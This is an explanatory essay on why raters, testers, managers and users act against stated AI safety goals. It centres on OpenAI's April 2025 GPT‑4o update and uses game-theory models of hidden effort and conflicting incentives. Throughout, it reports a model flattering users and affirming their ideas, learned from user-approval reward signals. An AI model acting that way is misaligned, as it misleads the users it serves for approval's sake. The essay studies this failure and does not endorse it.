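# Why raters, users and developer staff act against a stated AI safety goal, and how oversight can respond

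## Who carries out a stated safety goal, and what is an incentive conflict?

A stated safety goal is any AI safety aim that an organisation has declared, for example in a model specification (a description of how a model should respond), a safety framework (a plan for handling dangerous capabilities) or a usage policy. The people who have to carry it out include contractors who rate a model's answers, engineers who train the model on those ratings, testers who examine the result, managers who decide whether to release it, and members of the public who use it. They all have interests of their own, such as earning a wage, winning a promotion, meeting a deadline or being entertained. Sometimes these interests create an incentive conflict, in which a person gains by acting against a goal they are supposed to serve.

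### From the document to the product

One stated safety goal is "do not flatter users". It targets sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, rules out sycophancy in its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) writes that the assistant exists to "help the user, not flatter them", and gives worked examples. In one, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku that ignores the traditional five-seven-five syllable count. A warm answer is fine if it points out the departure, but one that praises the poem without mentioning the syllables counts as a violation.

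Employees write these rules. Anyone at the company can propose a change, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026); dozens of people have contributed text, and a group drawn from many departments approves the final version. Employees can therefore sharpen the goal, soften it or add an exception. They revised the Model Spec again on 18 August 2026, partly to clarify how a model should handle false premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). The wording alone does not make a model comply. OpenAI describes the document as a target for training and testing, usually up to three months ahead of how its models behave.

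Raters, people who judge or compare AI outputs for pay, turn the stated goal into training data. The method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which engineers train a model towards outputs that score highly with a reward model, a second model that predicts which outputs people will prefer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired 40 contractors using a screening test, had them write sample answers, and then had them rank competing outputs for some of the roughly 33,000 prompts used to train the reward model. For the haiku, a rater would see two or more answers and mark the best one. The training data would record which answer she preferred and very little else about her judgment. Some early projects let raters grade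 how strongly they preferred an answer on an eight-point scale, but engineers still reduced each grade to a win or loss for training, as Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

The reward model gives every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. Two scores together yield a predicted chance that a rater will pick the first answer over the second:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

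Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and an answer with a one-point lead is preferred about 73% of the time. Engineers adjust the model until its predictions fit the raters' recorded choices, so the scores reflect the raters' habits. In an invented example, careful raters prefer the candid haiku answer to the flattering one 80 times in 100, which gives the candid answer a lead of about 1.4 points. If 30% of the raters stop reading and click the flattering answer because it sounds nicer, the candid answer wins only 56 times in 100 and its lead drops to about 0.24. At 40%, it wins 48 times in 100, and the reward model scores the flattering answer higher. Careless raters who clicked at random would shrink the lead without reversing it, so the damage depends mostly on whether careless raters favor the same answer.

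Developer staff, the employees and managers of the company that builds the model, decide how to use the scores. During training, the model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes combining several reward signals, which cover whether responses are correct, helpful, safe, in line with the Model Spec and liked by users. Staff set the weight of each signal, and an engineer who raises the weight on users' approval can lower the scores of candid responses without changing the published goal. Staff also influence ratings directly when AI models supply some of the feedback that once came from people, as Lambert describes, because someone at the company has to tell those models what to look for.

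An evaluator is a person or body that tests a model or audits its developer, from inside or outside the company. In May 2025 OpenAI said its evaluations included automated tests on fixed datasets, hands-on sessions in which experienced staff talk to the model, safety tests, and red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. Evaluators can change what gets measured and how forcefully they report a problem. Whether that matters depends on which results can stop a release. The OpenAI tests that could block a release at that time dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, while staff used the tests for hallucination and deception more to track general progress.

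A candidate that looked good then went into an A/B test, a trial that gives different versions of a product to different users and compares their behaviour. Managers read all of these results and could release the model, hold it or send it back.

Users also give feedback when they press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, choose between two answers shown side by side, and return the next day or not. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* confirms that the company uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training. A user who gives a thumbs-up to empty praise for a bad haiku is therefore doing a rater's work, without being paid or having seen the raters' instructions.

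The finished product often fails to meet the stated goal. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' specifications, reports significant gaps. OpenAI gives four reasons for the gaps in its own models: training lags behind new versions of the specification, training can accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, no training covers every situation, and a model can generalise in unintended ways. All four are plausible, but they leave out the possibility that someone helping to carry out the goal knew what it required and had a reason to do something else.

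### Principals, agents and hidden effort

In economics, a principal is a party that delegates a task, and an agent is the party that carries it out, with interests and information of its own. An agent in this sense is a person or a firm, not an autonomous AI system. One party can hold both roles. For example, a developer often buys ratings from a data vendor that recruits the raters, so the vendor is the developer's agent and the raters' principal. Lambert reports a recurring pattern of vendors failing to deliver what they had agreed to until the customer threatened legal or financial action, though he gives no count of such cases.

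Users fit the scheme badly. Nobody hired them to make the model honest, and most have never read the goal that their feedback affects. A usage policy limits what they do with the model but hardly affects which responses they rate highly. When a user's thumbs-up works against the goal, the word "supposed" in the definition of an incentive conflict applies much less strongly than it does to a contractor with a manual.

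Delegation becomes difficult when the principal can see the result but not the work behind it, a problem called hidden effort. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) models this problem for raters. The company offers a contract, and the rater then chooses any level of quality from 0 to 1. According to the paper, unmonitored raters will give random answers to save effort. That is more an assumption about human nature than a measurement, but companies do have trouble seeing how much effort raters make. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), the company can judge a rater only by examining a limited sample of her work. Effort is especially hard to detect when raters compare two answers, because a random choice is right half the time and careful people also disagree. The same problem arises with testers, since one who spent an afternoon on a model and one who spent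 two weeks can both report that they found no problems.

### Payoff, equilibrium and mixed strategy

The next part uses terms from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. All the numbers below are invented.

A payoff is a number for how much an outcome is worth to a person, counting everything the person cares about. Say a rater earns 50 cents per comparison. Careful reading takes her four minutes per comparison, so she earns $7.50 an hour. Skimming takes one minute, so she earns $30 an hour. She also takes pride in honest work and would give up $10 an hour for it, which raises her payoff for careful reading to $17.50. Skimming still has the higher payoff, so she skims even though she cares about honest work.

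An equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each person, from which nobody can gain by changing only their own. Suppose a vendor pays two raters a bonus whenever their answers match. The bonus is worth 3 to each, and careful reading costs 1. Two readers always agree with each other, and so do two raters who simply click the longer answer; a reader and a clicker agree half the time. Each cell gives the first rater's average payoff, then the second's:

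| | Second rater reads | Second rater clicks the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| **First rater reads** | 2, 2 | 0.5, 1.5 |
| **First rater clicks the longer answer** | 1.5, 0.5 | 3, 3 |

If both read, a rater who switches to clicking lowers their payoff from 2 to 1.5, so both keep reading. If both click, a rater who starts to read lowers their payoff from 3 to 0.5, so both keep clicking. Both are equilibria, and only the first gives the company what it paid for. An equilibrium is stable, but it can be bad for people outside the game or, in other examples, for the players themselves.

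Sometimes no fixed pair of choices is stable. For example, a rater may have two batches to finish but time to do only one properly, while her supervisor has time to check only one. She gains 1 if he checks the batch she did properly and loses 1 if he checks the one she skimped on; his payoffs are the reverse. If he always checks the first batch, she skimps on the second. Once he notices and checks the second, she skimps on the first. They can instead use mixed strategies, choosing among actions at random with fixed probabilities. If each tosses a fair coin to pick a batch, neither can raise their average payoff above zero by switching strategy alone, so the pair of coin tosses is an equilibrium.

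### Telling an incentive conflict from other causes

When a rater marks the flattering haiku answer as better, the dataset records the same click whatever her reason was. An incentive conflict is only one possible reason. The test for one is whether the behaviour would change if the payoff changed but the person's knowledge and ability stayed the same.

If a rater cannot count syllables reliably, higher pay will not help her today, but training might. A screening test like the one Ouyang and colleagues used can catch this lack of skill, but it cannot show whether a capable rater will make the effort once she has the job.

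Fatigue is harder to separate from an incentive conflict. After some hours a rater stops noticing things and needs rest, whatever the pay. But tired people can often make more effort for money, and pay per item is a reason to work too long. It is sensible to call a rater tired if they can no longer do the work, and to call it an incentive conflict if they still could but find that it isn't worth the strain.

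People at any level can lack the information they need to carry out a safety goal. A rater's instructions may not mention flattery, for example. OpenAI later wrote that in the spring of 2025 none of its deployment evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy, so the people who approved releases had no such measure to consider. A different bonus would not have given them one at the time, but incentives may explain why nobody had built the test.

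Finally, she may sincerely disagree with the goal because she thinks a beginner needs encouragement more than a lecture on syllables. Lambert lists as an open question whether professional raters follow their instructions or their own values. Disagreement also exposes a weakness in the test, because a large enough bonus would make most dissenters comply, and it would then look as if money had been the problem. The test should therefore remove what the person gains by departing from the goal, without adding a reward for serving it. For example, if the company pays by the hour and sets no quota, a rater who skimmed to earn more no longer has a reason to hurry, but one who believes in encouragement will still choose the flattering answer.

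A company can run this test on raters by randomly assigning them to groups with different pay terms. Nobody can rerun a single release decision with the manager's bonus removed, so claims about managers must rely on weaker evidence, such as documents, testimony and comparison with other cases. Identifying the cause is worth the effort because different causes need different remedies. A longer manual won't help if a rater understood the short one but skimmed the material being rated, and fining someone for honest dissent may suppress a sound objection to the rule.

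*Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) argues that many safety protocols treat the people involved as "benign or static components", when trainers, raters, auditors and developers may have incentives of their own and depart from procedure. The criticism is generally fair, although the two studies of hidden effort among raters are exceptions. The paper proposes a way to allocate scarce audits against an attacker who has studied the auditor's habits, and concedes that this assumes a very strong adversary. Most of the people who carry a safety goal from document to product are not adversaries of this kind. A rater who skims, for example, wants her $30 an hour and has no wish to make the model worse.

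## How did a flattering version of ChatGPT pass its checks in April 2025?

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. Nobody involved seems to have wanted a worse product. OpenAI explained the failure in two public posts. Seven months later, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) gave a fuller history in the New York Times, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, for which they interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs. The company and the employees agree on the order of events but differ on how clear the testers' warnings were.

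### How the update came to favour flattery

OpenAI had already ruled out flattery in the 11 April edition of its *Model Spec* (2025). Under that document, the model should act as a "firm sounding board" when users want their work criticised, and the facts it gives should stay the same whether or not the user has revealed an opinion. It should not tell even white lies to make someone feel better.

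OpenAI says its engineers test many small changes separately and then combine them into one model. The April update included changes to user feedback, memory and data freshness. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

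Invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a user shows the model a poor business plan. The main signal scores a candid answer 2.0 and a flattering one 1.5, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.5 and 1.5. If the training program adds the thumbs signal with weight $w$, the candid answer's lead is

$$(2.0 + 0.5w) - (1.5 + 1.5w) = 0.5 - w$$

At a weight of 0.3, the candid answer still leads by 0.2. If the memory and data changes each take 0.15 off the lead, all three changes pass when tested separately, because the candid answer stays ahead each time. Together they take 0.6 off a lead of 0.5, so training starts to push the model towards flattery.

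OpenAI did not give the real weights. It said it had no evidence that memory broadly increases sycophancy, so user feedback is the better-supported cause. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report that the teams who later examined the update blamed the heavy weight given to exchanges that users had liked.

Users' clicks differ from hired raters' judgments because users are judging feedback on their own plans, whereas a hired rater often judges answers to a stranger's question. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer.

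OpenAI was training models on users' approval before April. People who worked on GPT‑4o told the Wall Street Journal that it had learned from users' choices between answers shown side by side, a comparison ChatGPT presented millions of times a day. Low (2025) reposted their account in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. They said that prerelease versions trained heavily on these choices improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors pick the better of two models' answers. Some staff warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept using them because users liked the results.

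### What the testers reported and what the managers decided

For the April update, staff picked the handful of candidates that scored highest on intelligence and safety tests, out of many, then A/B tested them with some users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers from one candidate, which staff came to call HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. In its own account, OpenAI says only that offline tests generally looked good and that the users who tried the model seemed to like it.

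The A/B test was a weak check on flattery because it measured much the same thing as the new training signal. OpenAI says the results it compares include thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A model trained to get thumbs-up ratings will probably do well on a test that counts them, whether it gets them by being useful or by praising people.

Staff also held their usual hands-on sessions, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks". OpenAI wrote that testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about the change in tone and style, though some said the behaviour felt slightly off. The newspaper's sources describe a sharper warning. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had reported that HH felt off. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that HH tried too hard to prolong conversations and affirmed users in exaggerated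 terms. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

The managers are more to blame if they heard that HH flattered people, because they then knew that it broke a published rule. If they heard only that its tone was odd, they had little evidence to weigh against a series of good results. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed sycophancy on Slack but never used the word in its test findings. It is impossible to tell without the Slack messages.

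OpenAI says its managers had to decide whether to withhold the update based only on testers' subjective reports, and that they launched it because the users who tried it had responded well. The company later acknowledged that this was the wrong decision.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune that over the weekend users complained about the new personality on social media and posted examples of it. One user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday staff changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

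OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known internally as GG. The company described GG as more balanced, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of those updates. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

### Was it only a missing test?

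Perhaps the managers could not see the problem because they had no deployment test for sycophancy, as Lambert argues. Some well-respected people in AI told him they thought the change was intentional, but he replies that they are attributing to malice "a simple training (and evaluation, so, tooling) error". He argues that researchers habitually trust measurements over gut feelings, and here they had something like hundreds of measurements to weigh against a few testers' impressions. He also points out that heavier use raises OpenAI's costs, and that the people who train model behaviour at the leading laboratories told him they were not thinking about user retention.

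Managers quickly withdrew HH once they learned how it behaved, which fits his explanation but doesn't prove it. The public complaints gave them new information about HH but also put them under pressure to withdraw it, and either could explain their decision. The choice of GG is harder to explain by ignorance. By then everyone knew about the flattery, and the company accepted some of it to keep a model that was better at maths and coding. Even a perfect test would not have removed this trade-off between two things OpenAI wanted.

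Lambert's conversations about retention also cover only some of the people involved. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update, and by April 2025 the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure of success, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. An engineer who never thinks about retention can still build a dozen candidate versions, from which a manager picks the one that brings the most people back. Pressure for growth then affects the manager's choice, even if nobody who trained the model feels it.

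OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its deployment process, although it knew about the risk. By its own account, staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT‑4o for a while, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of that process. A test was feasible, since Anthropic, the competitor that makes Claude, had built a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. OpenAI did track usage. Turley said on the record that in early 2023, about two years before the April 2025 update, the company hired an audience measurement firm to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. He said this was controversial because some colleagues did not see why usage mattered. By the time of GPT‑4o, according to the Wall Street Journal's sources, internal dashboards showed daily user counts, and the company promoted the model's contribution to them at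 staff meetings.

The missing test therefore seems at least partly due to what OpenAI chose to measure. Counting visits is easier than grading flattery, which could innocently explain why OpenAI did it first. But two years is a long gap for a company with OpenAI's resources, and people tend to put their effort into whatever their employer measures. However, none of the employees' accounts shows that a manager's pay or promotion depended on releasing HH. They show what the company tracked and celebrated, which is weaker evidence of an incentive conflict than a bonus contract would be.

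OpenAI disputes that return rates conflict with users' interests. Hannah Wong, a spokesperson, told the New York Times that the company watches whether users return because it shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". That is often true, but in a study that OpenAI ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology from the autumn of 2024, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The researchers surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. Heavy use may not have caused these outcomes, since lonely or distressed people may use a chatbot more, but a high return rate alone cannot show that users are better off.

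### Did OpenAI keep its promises?

In its post of 2 May 2025, OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as issues that can block a launch. It committed to act on qualitative evidence even when A/B tests look good. Under this rule, the testers' unease about HH could have been enough to stop its release. OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy before deployment, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. The blocking rule matters most, but it still depends on a manager being willing to stop a launch when the A/B results are good.

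Growth soon became more urgent. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. Four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that he wrote of "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and said that the newer, safer chatbot was not connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Staff therefore had a growth target and a deadline only six months after the pursuit of users' approval had gone wrong, although a company can meet such a target honestly, for example by making its product faster or more accurate.

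In December Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google. In a memo reported by the Wall Street Journal, he told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals" and said OpenAI should be at the top of rankings like LM Arena. OpenAI told the Journal that it had adjusted its training so user feedback would not carry too much weight, and that it balances this feedback with expert review and extensive testing. The pressure continued into 2026. ChatGPT missed its target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

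Some evidence points to better behaviour. GPT‑5, which replaced GPT‑4o as the default in August 2025, validated users less and pushed back against delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the advocacy group Common Sense Media compared the two and found GPT‑5 better at detecting mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that built up over long conversations. OpenAI has also announced at least one routine update. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the company said a new default model, GPT‑5.5 Instant, would be more accurate and more personal. The announcement fits the promise to communicate, but it does not show whether anyone considered blocking the model.

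The promise about launches also did not cover models already on sale. After users objected to losing GPT‑4o, OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers and kept it until 13 February 2026. It still scored highest for sycophancy of the company's models when it was withdrawn, according to a TechCrunch story summarised in Liberal.gr's *Η OpenAI αποσύρει το GPT-4o εν μέσω νομικών και κοινωνικών πιέσεων*. OpenAI said it retired the model because traffic was declining. But its officials said in internal meetings that they found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*.

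Court filings have not settled the matter either. Florida's lawsuit of June 2026 alleges that OpenAI cut safety testing to one week and that Altman overruled staff who wanted longer. These allegations concern GPT‑4o's original launch in May 2024, a year before the promises (Fox Business, *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*). In October 2026 eight more states sued, alleging that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable in ways that can reinforce dangerous beliefs. No court has yet established these claims (Geo News, 2026, *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge*). OpenAI answered that no system is perfect and pointed to its protections for teenagers (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*).

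A company that holds back a flattering model has little reason to announce it, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the company has kept its promise or has never had to act on it. The best evidence would be OpenAI's internal launch approvals since May 2025, including the testers' objections and the managers' replies. The lawsuits could make some of those records public.

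## Why would someone who accepts the goal still act against it?

The OpenAI staff who released the flattering update seem to have agreed that ChatGPT should not flatter people. Acting against a rule you agree with can be a mistake or hypocrisy, but it can also result from an incentive conflict. Political scientists and economists described several versions of this problem between 1986 and 1991, while studying elections, schools and sales teams. Their models fit AI companies fairly well, though it is tempting to explain too much with them.

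### When one choice counts in several arenas

In *Nested Games and Rationality*, the opening chapter of a book on European politics, Tsebelis (1990) looks at choices that seem to hurt the people who make them. He assumes that people pursue their goals as effectively as they can. If someone with adequate information still appears to choose badly, he argues, the observer has overlooked part of the situation.

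An arena is a setting in which a person's choice has consequences for them, such as an election, a party or a job. Tsebelis calls the one an observer is watching the principal arena. When a choice looks poor there, the observer may have missed gains or losses in other arenas that make it the best choice overall. The observer may also have missed that the person is trying to change the rules to gain a new option. Tsebelis calls both situations nested games. In principle, an analyst could solve one giant game covering every arena and every possible rule. Since nobody can do that in practice, Tsebelis analyzes the game in the principal arena and lets its payoffs vary with events in the others.

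One of his examples is the Finnish presidential election of 1956. An electoral college of 300 members chose the president, and if nobody won a majority in the first round, the top two candidates advanced to a second. The Communists had 56 votes and preferred the agrarian candidate, Urho Kekkonen. Yet 42 of them voted for the Socialist, Karl-August Fagerholm, whom they disliked intensely, to knock out the conservative incumbent, Paasikivi, who would have beaten Kekkonen in a second round. Fagerholm got 114 votes, Kekkonen 102 and Paasikivi 84. The Communists then all voted for Kekkonen, who won by 151 to 149.

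The Socialists could have stopped Kekkonen by withdrawing Fagerholm, which would have left Kekkonen facing Paasikivi. Tsebelis attributes their failure to do so to a second arena, the party itself, where Socialist leaders would have had to tell activists and voters why they were dropping a successful candidate. Communist leaders could vote tactically much more easily, because Kekkonen came from another party and Communists expected their members to obey decisions.

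Approving a model that flatters users is a poor choice for safety, but it may be an engineer's best choice overall once she considers her deadline, her next promotion and her standing with her team. Pressure from rival companies can influence her through any of these. Someone could also approve a release as part of an effort to change the rules. For example, a safety lead might approve a release she has doubts about in exchange for a rule that lets her team block the next one. Anyone who looked only at the first release would think she had given in.

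Rule changes can just as easily weaken a safety goal. Tsebelis distinguishes rules that benefit nearly everyone from rules that help one coalition against another. A product team that gets flattery tests changed from blocking to advisory settles many future disputes in its own favor. Tsebelis admits that his account of rule changes is less rigorous than his account of arenas, because a complete theory of political innovation is hard to develop.

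### A tester with a doubt

Invented numbers make the trade-off between arenas easier to see. Suppose a tester suspects that a new model flatters people. Raising the doubt is worth 2 to her because she cares about users and wants to do her job well. With probability $p$, it will also cost her 5 in career terms, perhaps through a bad review or a reputation for being difficult. If staying silent is worth 0, her average payoff from speaking is

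$$2 - 5p$$

This is positive when $p$ is below 0.4. At a 30% risk she gains 0.5 on average by speaking. At a 50% risk she loses 0.5 on average, so she keeps quiet, even though she cares about the goal just as much.

More generally, if speaking is worth $v$ and the possible career cost is $c$, silence pays when $p$ exceeds $v/c$:

| What changes | Value of speaking | Career cost | Silence pays when $p$ exceeds |
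|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 5 | 0.4 |
| A bad review would also cost her a bonus | 2 | 10 | 0.2 |
| She could easily move to an equally good job | 2 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| The doubt concerns a more serious harm | 4 | 5 | 0.8 |
| She thinks managers are half as likely to listen | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |

If she valued speaking at more than 5, she would do it even if she were certain to pay the price.

A change in the probability can move her across the threshold without changing the threshold itself. If the company cuts the risk from 50% to 30%, she starts to speak. If it cuts the risk from 90% to 60%, a reduction of a third, she still says nothing, and managers may wrongly conclude that the reform was useless. Her decision depends on her own estimate of the risk, so testers can stay silent at a company that has never punished anyone for raising a doubt if they believe it would.

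The threshold also limits which doubts managers hear about. At a 50% risk, testers withhold every doubt worth less than 2.5 to them. Ten testers might each notice a different minor problem and not report it, so managers would get a clean report on a model with ten small problems. Relying on such reports is a bad way to catch a fault that builds up from several small changes, as in April 2025.

Real testers can also soften a warning. Suppose the tester can say that the model feels "a bit off" instead of saying that it breaks the rule on flattery. The vague warning is worth only 1 to her, but it also puts only 1 at risk, so its average payoff is $1 - p$. At a 50% risk, a plain warning gives her −0.5 on average, silence gives her 0 and the vague warning gives her 0.5. She prefers the vague warning whenever the risk is between 25% and 100%. This could explain why OpenAI's testers reportedly used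 vague words about the April update, although people also speak vaguely when they have only a vague impression.

### When the company measures only part of the job

Speaking up may hurt the tester's career, but so may careful work, because it leaves her less time for whatever her manager measures. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study jobs in which several tasks compete for one person's attention. They begin with a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while critics expect them to focus on the basic skills that are tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which aren't.

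The same thing can happen to a tester who spends $t_1$ hours a week running scripted tests and $t_2$ hours looking for failures that nobody has written a test for. Her manager can count the scripted hours but cannot tell how well she has used the others. She finds both kinds of work satisfying at first and tires as the hours add up. If the company pays a bonus of $a$ dollars per scripted hour on top of her fixed wage, suppose the hours are worth this much to her:

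$$(30+a)t_1 + 30t_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(t_1^2 + t_2^2 + t_1t_2\right)$$

The two 30s stand for the satisfaction she gets from her work, in dollars per hour, and the last part is fatigue. The product $t_1t_2$ means that time on one task makes the other more tiring. She adds hours to each task until one more would gain her nothing, which happens when

$$30 + a = t_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}t_2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 30 = t_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}t_1$$

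Solving the two equations gives

$$t_1 = 20 + \tfrac{4}{3}a \qquad \text{and} \qquad t_2 = 20 - \tfrac{2}{3}a$$

Without a bonus, she spends 20 hours on scripted testing and 20 on open-ended search. A $6 bonus raises her scripted testing to 28 hours and cuts her open-ended search to 16. She works four more hours in total, and her manager sees a large improvement in the only figure available.

The company loses one hour of search for every two hours of scripted testing it gains. If a scripted hour is worth $40 to the company and an hour of search is worth $80, the gain and the loss are both $320, and the company has paid a bonus for nothing. If an hour of search is worth $100, the company is $80 worse off before it pays her. Applied to this example, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus is

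$$a^* = \frac{B_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}B_2}{1 + \tfrac{3}{4}r\sigma^2}$$

Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are what an extra hour of each task is worth to the company, $r$ is how much the tester dislikes risk, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the count of scripted work. With values of $40 and $80, the best bonus is zero even if the company measures scripted work perfectly, because it cannot measure the other task.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider workers who find an hour of one task exactly as tiring as an hour of the other. Any bonus for the measured task, however small, then leads them to put all their effort into it. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the employer does best to pay a fixed wage, because the worker then gains nothing by favouring either task and is willing to divide the time as the employer asks.

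This argument for weak incentives assumes that people will do some work without extra pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom explicitly suppose that a worker may enjoy the job up to some limit. A tester who did only what earned a bonus would not search for unexpected failures under any of these contracts. The argument also assumes that the tasks compete for attention. If running scripted tests made it easier to notice unexpected failures, a bonus for the tests could increase both testing and searching.

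Holmstrom and Milgrom's evidence comes from ordinary businesses. In the electronics industry, the difficulty of measuring each person's sales was the best predictor of whether a firm employed its own sales staff or used independent agents. Fast-food companies typically gave managers of company-owned restaurants no explicit bonus based on sales or profits, while franchisees kept at least 90% of sales. Both patterns fit the model, but Holmstrom and Milgrom did not run an experiment to see whether workers shifted their effort when an employer changed their incentives.

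OpenAI was in a similar position before the April update, when it celebrated daily user counts but had no deployment test for flattery. Praise can work like a bonus for people who want it. OpenAI could add a test for flattery, but staff may then neglect whatever the test leaves out. It could also celebrate user counts less. Or it could split the job, since Holmstrom and Milgrom find that employers should group easily measured tasks into one job and hard-to-measure tasks into another. One team could then run scripted tests under strong incentives while another searched for new failures on a fixed salary. Holmstrom and Milgrom concede that their model exaggerates how freely an employer can separate tasks.

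### When several bosses want different things

The tester may also answer to more than one person. *Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) analyses cases in which several principals independently try to influence the same agent. One of its examples is a brand manager who reports to both the marketing and the finance vice-presidents, each of whom has some control over the manager's pay. In an AI company, a safety lead and a product manager might both contribute to a tester's annual review.

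In their model, each principal offers rewards that depend on the result, and the agent cares only about the total. One supportive boss may not be enough. Suppose the safety lead promises the tester from the earlier example credit for raising doubts, which increases the value of speaking from 2 to 3. The product manager makes it known that he won't work again with anyone who delays a launch, which doubles the career cost from 5 to 10. The tester now stays silent if the risk of that cost is above 30%, down from 40%. All three may sincerely support the company's rule against flattery.

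However, Bernheim and Whinston show that conflicting principals can reach the same result as cooperating ones when the agent doesn't mind risk, has no preference among the possible actions, or already prefers the action that is best for the principals as a group. In other cases, they generally do not. A tester who worries about her career probably does mind risk, so the less favourable result seems more relevant to her.

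Effort can fall short even when everyone wants more of it, because of what economists call free-riding. Suppose another week of testing would bring the safety lead and the product manager a combined benefit of 6, and the tester would need 4 in extra rewards to do it. If the lead and the manager acted together, they would offer those rewards. When they act separately, under some further conditions on the rewards, each behaves as if weighing half the benefit, 3, against the full 4, so neither makes the offer.

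Bernheim and Whinston suggest that the bosses make their offers to an intermediary, who alone decides how to reward the agent. In an AI company, this could be a head of testing who hears from both the safety lead and the product manager and writes every tester's review. The arrangement works only if the company stops the bosses from dealing with testers directly. Otherwise, the product manager could get around it by privately offering a tester a better job on his team. Even a perfect solution would serve only the bosses' combined interests, and the product's users are not among the bosses. If the safety lead and the product manager agree on a bad release, coordination will help them carry it out.

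### Could the explanation ever be wrong?

An analyst who is free to look for other arenas can explain almost any choice. If the tester speaks, the analyst can say she values her integrity, and if she stays silent, that she fears for her career. Critics can reasonably object that such a theory explains nothing because it would fit whatever people did.

Explaining a choice by a second arena can be unnecessary, as the Finnish presidential election may show. Tsebelis says the Socialists kept Fagerholm as their candidate because dropping him would have caused trouble inside the party. But Fagerholm lost by only two votes, and a single elector changing sides would have produced a tie. His party may have kept him simply because it thought he could win. If so, the presidential contest alone explains the decision.

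Tsebelis anticipated part of this complaint. In an extract from the second chapter of his book, on Krimpedia's wiki page *Nested Games*, he concedes that his definition of rationality "may seem tautological" but denies that it is. He points to rival approaches, such as psychoanalysis and theories that ignore individual actors. These alternatives show that his assumption is a choice, but they don't show that a particular explanation based on it could be proved wrong.

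Tsebelis has a better answer elsewhere in the first chapter, where he claims that political context matters "in predictable ways". In France, for example, coalition parties are supposed to pass their votes to whichever partner is ahead after the first round, but they do so unevenly. He argues that the balance of forces in each constituency determines how well they cooperate. Election results could contradict that claim. Dobuzinskis (2017), in the draft conference paper *Game Theory*, is less optimistic about game theory as a whole and calls its predictive power "arguably" disappointing in some contexts.

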